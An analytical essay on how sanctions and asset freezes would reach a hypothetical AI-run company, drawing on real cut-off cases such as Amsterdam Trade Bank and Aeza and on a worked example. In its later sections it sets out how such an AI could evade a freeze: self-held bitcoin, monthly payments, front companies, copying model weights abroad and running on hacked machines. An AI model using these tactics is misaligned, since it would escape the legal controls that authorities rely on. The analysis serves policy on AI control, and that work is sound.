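Under most US sanctions programs, except those on Iran and Cuba, a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company isn't a US person. But serving a sanctioned customer would usually involve the parent company's engineers and software, so the subsidiary would have to stop. A European customer can therefore lose its software because of American rules, as Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch lender, did in 2022.

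Britain and the EU claim less reach than the United States. OFSI looks for a "UK nexus", such as a British company that works abroad or directs a foreign subsidiary. A Malaysian provider with Malaysian owners, staff and suppliers would normally have no duties under either the British or the EU system.

### Secondary sanctions

A provider with no American link could still lose a great deal by serving Alpha. Under secondary sanctions, the United States can punish foreigners for dealings that American law doesn't otherwise forbid by cutting off business with them.

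The United States can designate a foreign provider for supporting a blocked company, as the cyber order allows. It can also act through banks. In December 2023 President Biden authorized the Treasury to restrict or close the American accounts of foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. A bank without such an account can hardly move dollars. Banks in China and Turkey afterward turned away many Russian payments, including some for ordinary goods.

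The provider would often decide by comparing expected revenue. Suppose the Malaysian data center earns $40 million a year, $3 million of it from Alpha. If it keeps Alpha and OFAC designates the data center, it loses its bank and its supply of chips, and its revenue falls to zero for the year. If the chance of designation is p, keeping Alpha brings in an expected $40 million × (1 − p), while dropping Alpha brings in $37 million, so dropping Alpha is better if p exceeds 7.5 percent. The real threshold is probably lower, because a designation can last much longer than a year.

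A provider with little to lose would make this calculation differently. A small data center that uses secondhand chips, takes cryptocurrency and already serves blocked customers might accept Alpha as a customer and charge it extra. North Korea and Russia have found suppliers like this for years. Secondary sanctions would therefore work best at keeping Alpha away from large, reputable providers, which also have most of the best hardware.

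### Laws that forbid compliance with American sanctions

Some governments forbid their own companies to obey certain American sanctions. A 1996 EU regulation prohibits EU companies from complying with the American laws listed in its annex, though a company can ask the Commission for an exemption if disobeying them would seriously damage its interests. Lawyers call the regulation the blocking statute, which is confusing because it blocks the effect of foreign laws and doesn't freeze any property.

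The leading case on the statute involved Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg. The bank depended on Telekom Deutschland for phone and Internet service. The United States put the bank back on the SDN List in November 2018, after withdrawing from the nuclear agreement with Iran. Within two weeks, Telekom canceled all of the bank's contracts with immediate effect. Telekom's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

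A Hamburg court made Telekom continue the service until the ordinary notice periods ran out. Telekom then gave ordinary notice, which German law let it do without stating a reason. Bank Melli argued that the real reason was American sanctions and that the blocking statute therefore made the cancellation void. A higher court in Hamburg referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

In December 2021, the Court held in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* that the ban on compliance applies even without an order from an American official. A company can still cancel a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with one of the listed American laws, it must prove that it had another reason.

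The Court then softened this considerably. A national court can declare the cancellation void, but it must weigh the effect on the company, including the economic losses it would suffer if it had to keep the contract. The national court can also consider whether the company asked the Commission for an exemption, which Telekom apparently hadn't. A provider with large American operations that asked for an exemption might therefore be able to end the contract, even if it plainly did so for fear of OFAC.

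An AI-run company would rarely benefit from this protection. When the Commission last overhauled the annex in 2018, it listed American laws on Cuba and Iran but not the cyber program. Under that list, a Finnish provider could drop Alpha because OFAC had blocked the company for hacking without breaking any rule, but it might still have to honor the notice period in its contract.

The result could be different if OFAC blocked Alpha under an Iran program, for example because Alpha had sold software to an Iranian oil company. Alpha could then go to a Finnish court and point to the timing of the cancellation, as Bank Melli did. The provider would have to show that it canceled for another reason, and an AI customer might well have given it one. If Alpha had signed up under a false name or hidden who made its decisions, the provider could say, perhaps truthfully, that it canceled because of the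 deception.

Britain kept a version of the EU statute when it left the EU. In 2021, China adopted rules that let its commerce ministry order companies not to comply with particular foreign laws. These rules could matter more because China has large data centers. A Chinese provider under such an order would have to choose between obeying its government and keeping its American business. Alpha would need to persuade the Chinese government that an AI-run company was worth protecting.

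## What happened when sanctioned customers lost their technology providers

Technology companies have often cut off sanctioned customers sooner than the law required, and sometimes much later. None of those customers was an AI-run company. The most useful cases involve three buyers of ordinary software and cloud services (a Dutch bank, an international court and an Indian oil refiner) and two hosting companies that OFAC accused of serving criminals.

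### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Amsterdam Trade Bank had about 23,000 savers, mostly in the Netherlands and Germany. It had held a Dutch banking license since 1994 and was moving from shipping and commodity finance into loans for small businesses. Russia's Alfa-Bank owned about 78 percent of it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the bank called itself independent and blamed Russia for the war, according to *Solvent but bankrupt*, an article in the trade finance magazine GTR.

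The EU sanctioned several of Alfa-Bank's Russian owners, but neither Alfa-Bank nor its subsidiary, Amsterdam Trade Bank. The Dutch finance minister, Sigrid Kaag, told parliament in written answers that European companies could keep working with Amsterdam Trade Bank because it had ensured that its sanctioned owners got no money from it and had no influence over it (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022). Britain and the United States were stricter. Britain listed Alfa-Bank on March 24, which also covered Amsterdam Trade Bank, and gave companies 30 days to end their dealings.

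OFAC designated the Dutch bank on April 6, according to its official notice (OFAC, 2022), and the Treasury announced the decision that day (U.S. Treasury, 2022). News reports give other dates. GTR's article puts the designation in mid-April, while the magazine's earlier *Dutch trade finance bank goes bust after Russia sanctions* gives April 7. The notice didn't appear in the Federal Register until April 18, which may explain the mid-April date. The legal ground for the designation was the bank's connection to Alfa-Bank, not anything the bank had done in Ukraine or Russia.

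OFAC's *General License No. 23* (2022), also dated April 6, gave Alfa-Bank's suppliers until just after midnight on May 6 to do whatever was ordinarily necessary to wind down their dealings with the bank and its majority-owned companies.

Microsoft took the bank's IT environment offline eight days before the bankruptcy, according to *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a summary of the later court case by the Dutch law firm VBK. That puts the shutdown at about April 14, eight days after the designation and three weeks before the license ran out. The bank lost its email, along with spreadsheets, committee reports and board minutes stored on Microsoft's servers.

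Amazon, which stored other data for the bank, gave notice that it would withdraw its services. Other software companies, mostly American, announced that they would end their licenses on May 6, according to the Dutch central bank (DNB) letter *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022). An IT company that connected the bank to SEPA, the European system for euro payments, also withdrew.

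The bank could also barely move money. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts, and several of the largest Dutch banks refused to carry out its payment orders. According to Kaag, EU law would have let the Dutch banks continue. They may have feared losing their own access to dollars.

Amsterdam Trade Bank decided to close down in an orderly way, but it needed its systems for that too. DNB wrote that the bank saw no chance of quickly finding replacement suppliers able and willing to serve it. An attempt to sell the bank fell through on the evening of April 21. The next day the bank asked a court to declare it bankrupt, and the court agreed. The bankruptcy came 16 days after OFAC designated the bank and two weeks before most of its American software licenses were due to end.

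The bank doesn't seem to have run out of assets. Its balance sheet still showed €953.8 million, down from about €1.4 billion when the war began, partly because nervous savers had withdrawn their money. It owed depositors about €708 million, roughly €246 million less than its assets, though it may have had other debts. Job van Hooff, one of the two bankruptcy trustees, called the bank "quite solvent and liquid" in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank* (2022).

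Later events support van Hooff. DNB's *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the Dutch deposit guarantee fund had recovered from the failed bank's assets everything it had paid the savers. Kaag told parliament that the bank went bankrupt mainly because it had lost operational control, for example over IT systems.

An AI-run company could fail in the same way even if it owned far more than it owed, and it might fail faster. The bank's managers could still meet, hire lawyers and file for bankruptcy after Microsoft turned off their email, but an AI couldn't do any of this if its provider had turned off the servers it ran on.

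Microsoft may have had a legal reason for acting early. The license covered winding down, and a cautious lawyer might doubt that this included email for a bank that was still open. But the bank had decided to close, which would be hard to do without email. The trustees thought Microsoft could have waited until May, according to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine.

But the license didn't require Microsoft to wait, because a supplier can refuse business that a license permits. An AI-run company could therefore lose its servers the same day it got a wind-down license from OFAC.

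### The order to hand over the bank's files

The trustees needed the bank's records to find its assets, sell its loans and investigate why it had failed. Dutch bankruptcy law requires any business that has a bankrupt company's records, including records in the cloud, to hand them over to the trustees. The business can't withhold them because of unpaid bills.

The trustees also set up a foundation, separate from the sanctioned group, that could receive the data. Amazon agreed to release 44 terabytes. Microsoft refused, arguing that nobody could force it to risk fines and criminal charges. It called the foundation a transparent attempt to get around the sanctions and told the trustees to ask the American and European authorities for an exemption first. The trustees' lawyer said getting one would take at least six months.

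On May 3, 2022, a judge in Amsterdam ordered Microsoft to give the trustees access within 48 hours and prohibited it from deleting anything. The penalty was €10 million for every 24 hours of delay and for every deletion, up to €100 million. Each €10 million penalty would have been more than three times Microsoft's 2023 settlement with OFAC.

Wessels (2023), in *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*, explains that the judge thought waiting for the authorities would take months and hurt thousands of creditors, and didn't find it plausible that Microsoft would violate the sanctions by giving court-appointed trustees access. The judge was also annoyed that Microsoft hadn't told the trustees which of its companies to sue. The order was against Microsoft's Irish subsidiary.

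Wessels, an insolvency scholar, had doubts about the decision. Most of the creditors were savers covered by the deposit guarantee, so they needed a quick settlement less urgently than it seemed. Dutch courts also readily treat a trustee as an offender when a bankrupt company breaks public law, so the trustees might have been taking a risk themselves.

VBK's summary suggests that Microsoft might have wanted to lose, because it could then point to a court order if American officials accused it of violating the sanctions. That is speculation, but it would make sense for a provider that faces penalties on both sides. Microsoft said only that it was looking for a solution that complied with both the ruling and the sanctions.

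Two days after the ruling, OFAC issued *General License No. 32* (2022), which allowed companies to wind down dealings with Amsterdam Trade Bank until July 12. The bank had gone bankrupt 13 days before OFAC issued the license.

The Dutch ruling would help the creditors of an AI-run company more than the AI itself. A trustee might use a similar law to get the company's contracts and accounts, and perhaps its model weights if a court treated them as business records. But the trustee would work for the creditors and would have no obvious reason to turn the AI back on.

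### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

Microsoft's services ended for one person at the International Criminal Court, not for the whole organization. President Trump's February 2025 order covered the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, but didn't block the court itself. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. *Life under sanctions*, an article about sanctioned court officials, also describes this.

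It isn't entirely clear who disconnected Khan. Heise's *Criminal Court*, from a German technology news site, reported that Microsoft had blocked the account. Microsoft answered in a statement that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports that Microsoft went further and claimed the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

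Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies. These versions of events are fairly consistent if Microsoft told the court that it could no longer serve Khan and the two then agreed on how to remove him.

On any of these accounts, Microsoft stayed close to its legal duty. OFAC tells health insurers to block only a sanctioned employee's part of a company plan, and Microsoft treated the court's software in much the same way. A provider might do the same with an AI on the SDN List that worked for an ordinary company under its own login.

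The court used the warning to look for other suppliers. By late 2025 it was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. In September 2026 it decided to stop using every IT system that belonged to a company under American jurisdiction, according to *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews.

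European suppliers weren't necessarily safer. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court that same month. The United States had not yet sanctioned the court as an institution, but ProcoliX apparently feared becoming a target itself.

The United States imposed full sanctions on the International Criminal Court on October 9, 2026, and gave the court and its supporters a six-month ultimatum, according to *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson 2026). A Treasury license issued the same day lets American software companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining the court's business software, with no end date. It also lets them handle financial transactions through the court's blocked bank accounts.

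The details of the license come from Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a Dutch newspaper report that included a State Department comment. Two weeks before the sanctions, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court. That report is unconfirmed and fits poorly with a license for companies that serve the court.

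If the Dutch report is right, the U.S. government can block an organization and deliberately keep its software running. The State Department explained that sanctions often include exemptions when these serve American economic and security interests. An AI-run company might get an exemption if, say, American hospitals depended on its software, but would be much less likely to get one if it mainly used its servers to steal cryptocurrency.

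### Nayara's lawsuit

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery on India's west coast, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns just over 49 percent of it. The EU put Nayara under an asset freeze on July 18, 2025. Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services.

Nayara complained that it had paid for its licenses in full and that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data. It also argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend service. This was probably right, because these sanctions were purely European.

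Microsoft's position under EU law was less clear. Its Irish subsidiary has to obey an EU freeze wherever the customer is. Its freedom to serve Nayara depended on whether business software counts as an economic resource. An oil refiner does use software to earn money, but email seems much less clearly an economic resource than a barrel of diesel.

Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on July 28. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, before any court ruling. Nayara had been without them for about eight days. Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about keeping the services running.

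Nayara's case is the most encouraging one for a sanctioned customer, but an AI-run company would find it hard to get the same result. Nayara has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, and the Indian government had objected to the EU's sanctions. The United States hadn't blocked Nayara. If OFAC had, Microsoft would have needed a license to settle the dispute by restoring service. The Delhi court never decided whether Microsoft had to serve Nayara, so the next customer can't rely on the case as a precedent.

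Nayara's employees could also keep refining oil and talking to lawyers while their email was down. Eight days without servers would stop an AI-run company completely, and customers who depended on it might leave before it came back.

### Funnull and Aeza

Funnull and Aeza were technology customers that also sold hosting. Their customers expected trouble with the authorities, and Aeza, at least, was much better prepared for sanctions than Amsterdam Trade Bank.

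On May 29, 2025, OFAC used the cyber order to designate Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. According to Willkie's *United States sanctions enablers of virtual currency investment scams* (2025), OFAC accused Funnull of buying IP addresses in bulk from cloud companies around the world and selling them to cybercriminals, who used them for fake investment sites. Funnull's infrastructure supported hundreds of thousands of scam websites, and American victims reported losing more than $200 million to scams that Funnull had directly facilitated.

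The FBI published a technical advisory at the same time to help companies find and take down websites connected to Funnull. American providers were legally required to stop dealing with Funnull.

In early July 2025, more than a month after Liu's designation, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Liu was still using accounts with several big American technology companies, including PayPal and GitHub. Microsoft had taken only eight days to cut off Amsterdam Trade Bank, but a bank with a large corporate contract is much easier to find in a customer database than one person with a few online accounts.

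It is harder to tell how much of Funnull's hosting business survived. Researchers can count scam websites, but they can't easily see who pays for the servers behind them, especially when the customer buys through a reseller.

The evidence on Aeza is better. Aeza is a Russian "bulletproof" host, meaning one that ignores complaints about what its customers do. On July 1, 2025, OFAC designated it, along with affiliated companies and four people who ran it, for renting servers to ransomware and data-theft groups. The security firm Silent Push noticed that from July 20 Aeza's IP addresses were moving to a network run by the company Hypercore.

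On November 19, OFAC designated Hypercore, a British-registered company, along with companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it said Aeza had also used. OFAC said Aeza's leaders had responded to the first sanctions by rebranding to hide their connection to the new infrastructure.

Aeza began its move 19 days after the first designation, and OFAC did not designate the company Aeza had moved to until day 141. Aeza clearly kept a working network in the meantime, though this doesn't show how many paying customers stayed or what the move cost. The sanctions weren't its only problem, because two of its leaders had been under arrest in Russia since April.

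Aeza's move to Hypercore is a real example of the problem with Alpha and Beta, the two companies run by the same AI. An AI that needed only a few ordinary servers could probably do what Aeza did. Moving a cluster of several thousand GPUs would be harder, because few companies have that much spare capacity and most would want to know who the customer was.

### Why providers act early

Some technology providers have gone further than sanctions required, which lawyers call over-compliance. Microsoft cut off Amsterdam Trade Bank three weeks before it had to, and ProcoliX stopped serving the International Criminal Court before the court was under sanctions. Adobe had earlier planned to close every account in Venezuela under an order that covered only the government.

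Suppose a bank with 93 employees, as many as Amsterdam Trade Bank had in the Netherlands, pays $50 per employee each month for office software. A provider that cuts the bank off a month early loses $4,650. If it serves the bank for one day too long, OFAC could currently fine it up to $377,700, and its lawyers might charge more than $4,650 to review the license. Customers also have trouble suing an American provider that acted in good faith.

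A provider has more reason to be patient with a large compute customer. If Alpha pays $2 million a month for GPUs, its provider might want to keep serving it until the last day of a wind-down license, and could afford lawyers to explain what the license covers. But the maximum fine would also be larger, at least $4 million for a month of illegal service.

Providers also differ in how they cut customers off. Amazon gave Amsterdam Trade Bank notice, while Microsoft turned the service off and then fought over the data. Even a day's notice might be enough for an AI-run company to copy its most important files, and a provider that suspected this could reasonably decide to give no notice.

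How long a customer lasts seems to depend heavily on whether it expected sanctions. Amsterdam Trade Bank relied on British and American systems, had no replacements ready, and failed in 16 days. The International Criminal Court had 20 months between the order against its prosecutor and the sanctions on the court itself, and spent part of that time changing suppliers. Aeza was already used to attempts to shut it down. An AI-run company might resemble any of the three, but one that knew of these cases would have good reason to prepare.

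### Cases that never became public

These cases are a poor guide to how often a cut-off works, because most cut-offs never make the news. We know about Amsterdam Trade Bank because it went bankrupt and its trustees went to court, and about Nayara because it sued. If Microsoft had correctly closed a small blocked company's account, probably nobody outside the two companies would have heard. Public cases may therefore make providers look more reckless than they usually are.

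The missing cases also include blocked customers that no provider noticed, and leaving them out would make sanctions look more effective than they are. Some of these cases come out years later. Microsoft shut down a Dutch bank in eight days, but its 2023 settlement with OFAC covered sales to blocked Russian companies that its screening had missed.

The difference was probably whether Microsoft recognized the customer. Amsterdam Trade Bank, the Criminal Court and Nayara all used their own names, and the sanctions against them were in the news. A provider would probably act just as quickly against an AI-run company that had opened its account under the name on the SDN List. If the company had bought its computing through a reseller or under another name, the provider might find out only when OFAC sent it a subpoena.

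## A worked example: ten million dollars in compute, credits and contracts

Suppose, for simplicity, that every provider recognizes its blocked customer on the first day. How much of an AI-run company's wealth would a designation then keep it from using?

Gamma is an invented company, run by an AI and registered in the Cayman Islands. It started with $10.0 million, some of it stolen cryptocurrency, and all its suppliers are American. On the day OFAC blocks it under the cyber program, it has $1.0 million left in an American bank. It paid $4.0 million for cloud credits and has used a quarter of them. It paid $3.6 million in advance for a 12-month GPU lease, which has run for four months. It paid contractors $0.8 million to label data and write software, and they have delivered half the work. It also owns servers that cost $0.6 million and sit in a data center in Ohio.

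### What the freeze catches

| Holding | Paid or held | Already used | Frozen or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1.0m | $0 | $1.0m |
| Cloud credits | $4.0m | $1.0m | $3.0m |
| GPU lease | $3.6m | $1.2m | $2.4m |
| Contractors | $0.8m | $0.4m | $0.4m |
| Own servers | $0.6m | $0 | $0.6m |
| Total | $10.0m | $2.6m | $7.4m |

The bank has to keep the $1.0 million in a blocked account that earns interest. Under the 2022 cyber regulations in the Federal Register, a broker holding the money could instead put it in a money market fund or Treasury bills, but nobody may invest it in anything that matures in more than 180 days.

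The cloud company must stop running Gamma's programs, because the ban on services applies despite any earlier contract. It must also preserve Gamma's claim to the $3.0 million of unused credits. If it followed OFAC's model for unearned insurance premiums, it would move that amount into a blocked account.

The same ban requires the GPU company to turn off Gamma's machines. The lease is also frozen, because OFAC's definition of property includes contracts and leaseholds. The GPU company would need a license to transfer the lease to another customer, and probably to cancel it.

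The contractors have to stop work and can't deliver anything more. This could be hard on a freelancer who took $20,000 in advance, did half the work and spent all the money on rent. If the contract entitles Gamma to a refund, the freelancer might have to pay $10,000 into a blocked account. OFAC tells insurers that circumstances may favor letting them pay innocent third parties, so it might license some relief here too.

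The data center must keep the servers, but it can't run them for Gamma or send them back. The cyber regulations don't require it to sell them, although OFAC could order a sale. Without a license, the data center can't collect its storage fees from Gamma's frozen cash, because blocked funds may not be used to maintain blocked equipment.

All of these suppliers must report to OFAC within 10 business days. CM Trade Law's *Reminder* (2026) explains that individuals as well as companies must file the later annual reports, which cover intangible property as well as bank accounts. A freelancer with a half-finished contract might therefore have to file an annual report.

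The same calculation works for any company:

B = C + G + P₁(1 − u₁) + P₂(1 − u₂) + …

The blocked value B is the company's cash C, plus the goods G it owns, plus the unused part of what it paid in advance on each contract. That unused part is P(1 − u), where P is the advance payment and u is the fraction the company has used. For Gamma, in millions of dollars, B = 1.0 + 0.6 + 4.0 × 3/4 + 3.6 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 7.4.

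B measures what Gamma can no longer use, at the price Gamma paid. It doesn't show how much money ends up in blocked accounts. That amount could be as much as $6.8 million if Gamma has a right to a refund on every contract, or as little as $1.0 million if it has no such right and the suppliers keep the rest.

The harm to Gamma could also be larger than B. Suppose Gamma leased the GPUs to train a model that needs the full 12 months. The four months it has used might have produced nothing that works, in which case most of that $1.2 million would be wasted too. If Gamma finished the model in the third month, it would lose much less.

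B can grow after the designation. If a customer pays Gamma $50,000 the following week and the payment reaches an American bank, the bank has to block it. Gamma can't easily borrow against the blocked property, because the cyber regulations prohibit anyone holding blocked funds from helping to pledge blocked assets as collateral.

### What a month of delay costs

The lease loses $0.3 million in value each month, whether or not Gamma uses the GPUs. If Gamma made all its purchases four months ago, it has also been using $0.25 million of credits and $0.1 million of contract work a month. At that pace, each month of delay leaves OFAC $0.65 million less to block.

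A designation four months later would therefore catch $4.8 million instead of $7.4 million, and a designation eight months later would catch $2.6 million. After a year only the cash and the servers would be left, worth $1.6 million at cost. This assumes that Gamma doesn't spend its cash, earn any more or renew its contracts.

Gamma could use the credits much faster if it expected trouble. A lease provides the same number of GPUs each month, but a cloud customer can often start more machines. If the provider let Gamma spend $100,000 a day, the remaining credits would last 30 days. A designation one month late would then catch $4.0 million, compared with $6.75 million at the normal pace.

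OFAC can save some of this by blocking Gamma while the investigation is still under way. A freeze three months earlier would catch about $1.95 million more.

Providers can cause further delay after the designation. If the GPU company checks the SDN List only when customers sign up, it might deliver another three months of computing to Gamma, worth $0.9 million. OFAC warns insurers about this problem and suggests that they also check at renewals and whenever the list changes. OFAC could fine the GPU company for those three months, but Gamma would already have used the computing.

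### Changing the facts

Suppose the GPU company is in Malaysia and keeps serving Gamma, despite the risk that OFAC will sanction it too. The frozen total then falls by the $2.4 million left on the lease, to $5.0 million.

OFAC would still have blocked about two-thirds of the original $7.4 million. But Gamma would have machines to run on for another eight months, and it could use them to earn money outside the United States for a new lease. B is therefore a poor guide to whether the AI keeps running, because a small contract abroad could matter more to Gamma than several million dollars of frozen credits.

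A purely domestic company would have none of its assets blocked, even though American companies would be holding the same assets. Suppose Gamma is a Delaware company with an American owner, and no foreigner has an interest in any of its property. OFAC couldn't designate Gamma under the current cyber order, and IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement would also protect its property.

The government would have to go to court instead. If getting an order took three months, Gamma would have used another $1.95 million by then, leaving about $5.45 million. A forfeiture case would reach only property that prosecutors could connect to a crime, which might be none of it if Gamma had earned its money lawfully.

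Now suppose Gamma is a Cayman company again, but nobody knows that an AI runs it. The secrecy doesn't help Gamma if OFAC has designated it by name for hacking, because the providers have to freeze its property regardless of who makes its decisions. Hiding the AI helps much more if the AI made its purchases through a second company that OFAC hasn't designated.

If Gamma secretly owns at least half of that second company, the company's property is blocked from the first day. But its providers don't know this, so they keep serving it. If they took six months to find out, only $3.7 million of the original $7.4 million would be left to freeze. If a human friend owns the second company and Gamma has no interest in its property, the property isn't legally blocked until there is another designation.

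A provider might notice the connection before OFAC does, for example because both companies use the same passwords or run the same unusual software. OFAC warns in *Questions on Virtual Currency* that the crypto wallet addresses it lists are probably incomplete, and it expects anyone holding a blocked person's coins at an unlisted address to block and report them. A cloud company that found Gamma behind another account should presumably block and report the credits similarly. If it blocked the wrong customer's credits, that customer could use OFAC's procedure for releasing funds blocked through mistaken identity.

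### What Gamma has already used

Gamma's $2.6 million of used compute and labor may have produced something more valuable than what is left. Gamma might now have a trained model, a large set of labeled data and some working software. Blocking can't undo that work or erase copies that Gamma has stored outside the reach of American companies.

If Gamma kept its only copy of the model with the American cloud company, it loses access to the model along with the credits. It also loses access to any data stored only on the servers in Ohio. A backup in another country would avoid this. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could copy in about 19 minutes.

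Gamma would still need a computer for the copy. It might use servers in its own building abroad, which no provider can turn off. Or it might use gaming computers, machines lent by volunteers, or hacked machines. Marino and Juels describe another option, a partnership between the projects ElizaOS and Oasis that lets developers run AI agents on a decentralized network of secure hardware. OFAC would then have no single hosting company to rely on, although the agent might still need a commercial AI model.

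These alternatives are much more useful for running a finished model than for training a large new one. A few gaming computers might run a modest model well enough to write software or send phishing emails, but they would be a poor substitute for several thousand GPUs with fast connections between them. A freeze that came after Gamma finished training might therefore do little to stop its current business but still make it hard to build a better model.

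Governments would need other tools for this kind of compute. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) listed measures that might support a worldwide halt to dangerous AI work. They thought it would be very hard to prevent people from using powerful models once criminals or the public had the weights.

Barnett and colleagues also rated how ready each measure was. They saw no technological hurdles to tracking shipments of AI chips or restricting the chips' use inside data centers. They gave the lowest rating, meaning that not even a working prototype existed, to monitoring or restricting consumer computers and to making models that run only on particular hardware. These estimates were preliminary, but they fit Gamma's situation. The ready measures mostly cover large data centers, where a blocking order already has a company to act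 on, and Gamma would next go to places those measures don't cover.

### Contracts compared with cash and cryptocurrency

Suppose Gamma hears a week in advance that OFAC is about to designate it. It can wire its $1.0 million in cash abroad within minutes. It can also use its cloud credits at $100,000 a day, or $0.7 million over the week. The lease and the contractors, at their usual pace, use up about another $0.09 million. About $5.6 million remains when the freeze takes effect.

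If Gamma had kept the whole $7.4 million in the bank, it could have moved all of it. Prepaid compute is harder to move because Gamma usually can't spend it anywhere else, and a sudden transfer of the lease to a friendly company would look like a sham. So turning cash into contracts makes a company's wealth easier to freeze if the company gets some warning.

Cash has one clear advantage for Gamma if the freeze catches it, because it keeps earning interest while unused GPU time loses value.

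Bitcoin that Gamma holds itself is much harder to stop than either. OFAC tells Americans who hold a blocked person's cryptocurrency to deny everyone access to it, though they can leave it as cryptocurrency and don't have to pay interest. An exchange that controls its customers' coins can deny access to them. But if Gamma has the only copy of the key, no American holds the coins, so none can deny access to them.

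*Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (Zola, Medina and Orduna, 2024) covers 43 people and companies whose Bitcoin addresses are on the SDN List. It found that the sanctions had worked against about half of them. The others kept moving money through the listed addresses and tended to convert it at exchanges rather than through services designed for money laundering.

Even the success rate of one-half may be too high. The study started from the addresses OFAC had published, so someone who switched to a new address might look like someone who had stopped. But the use of exchanges is encouraging for OFAC, since a company can block the money there.

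Stablecoins fall in between, because the company that issues them can often freeze them at a particular address. Tether (2026) announced in April that it had frozen $344 million of its dollar token, USDT, at two addresses in coordination with OFAC and American law enforcement. That brought the total it had frozen worldwide to more than $4.4 billion, as yyctrader reported in *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*.

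An owner can still escape a freeze by moving the tokens quickly, because the freeze is itself a blockchain transaction and the owner's transfer may go through first. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined freezes of USDT and a rival token, USDC, on the Ethereum blockchain up to August 2025. At least 7.3 percent of the sanctioned USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. These are shares of addresses, so they don't show how much of the money was moved in time.

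Gamma can't withdraw its eight months of prepaid GPU time in the seconds before a freeze, because the GPU company hasn't produced it yet. The contract is worth something only if that company, which has a known address, keeps its machines running for Gamma, and it only has to turn them off to end the service.

The best reason to think that converting money into contracts makes Gamma easier to stop is that losing its American providers could leave it with no way to pay a foreign one. If Gamma lost them all while holding $7.4 million in bitcoin, it could still look for a foreign provider, but if the $7.4 million were in American credits and leases, it would have nothing to pay with.

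An AI that expected sanctions might therefore keep its money in bitcoin and pay for compute one month at a time. It would probably have to pay more, say $430,000 a month for the GPUs instead of $300,000. Eight monthly payments would come to $3.44 million, while the prepaid lease costs $3.6 million, so paying monthly would be cheaper if OFAC cut Gamma off within the first eight months. If the cutoff came later, prepaying would be cheaper.

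Over a full year, paying monthly would cost Gamma $1.56 million extra, so the threat of a freeze could reduce how much compute Gamma can buy even if OFAC never designates it. The largest clusters also may not be available by the month, so Gamma might have to choose between protecting its money and getting the machines it wants.

An AI that holds cryptocurrency can lose it through error or attack, and blockchain transfers generally can't be reversed. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 and accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 after someone slipped it a malicious command. An AI that makes mistakes like these might be safer with a prepaid lease, at least until OFAC identifies and blocks the lease.

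### Spending money before anyone can freeze it

The opposing argument is that companies usually use compute before it can be frozen. Gamma has a lot to freeze because it paid for so much in advance, but a more careful company could buy compute only when it was ready to use it.

Suppose a company earns $650,000 a month and spends all of it on metered computing within a week of receiving it. It would use $7.8 million of services in a year but rarely have more than about $150,000 on hand, so a freeze on any given day would catch about 2 percent of a year's spending. The payments could be even smaller and more frequent. Marino and Juels mention x402, an open standard that lets websites charge AI agents in stablecoins, so an agent might pay for each service as it used it.

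This argument is correct about the money, and it shows a limit of the formula. B measures what the company has accumulated as of one day, so it can be tiny even for a very active company. OFAC could designate such a company at the right moment and still have almost nothing to report.

But the company still needs compute, and its American providers would have to stop selling it any. For an AI that spends its income on staying online and serving customers, this could do far more damage than losing $150,000. A company that spends its income quickly and saves nothing would also have little money for servers while it looked for a new provider.

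The argument is much stronger if the spending produces something that lasts. A trained model might be useful for years, wherever the company can find a machine to run it, while compute used to answer customers' questions is of no further use to the company. If the company spent its $7.8 million on training and copied the model abroad, OFAC could cut it off from every American provider the next day without taking away the main thing the money had bought.
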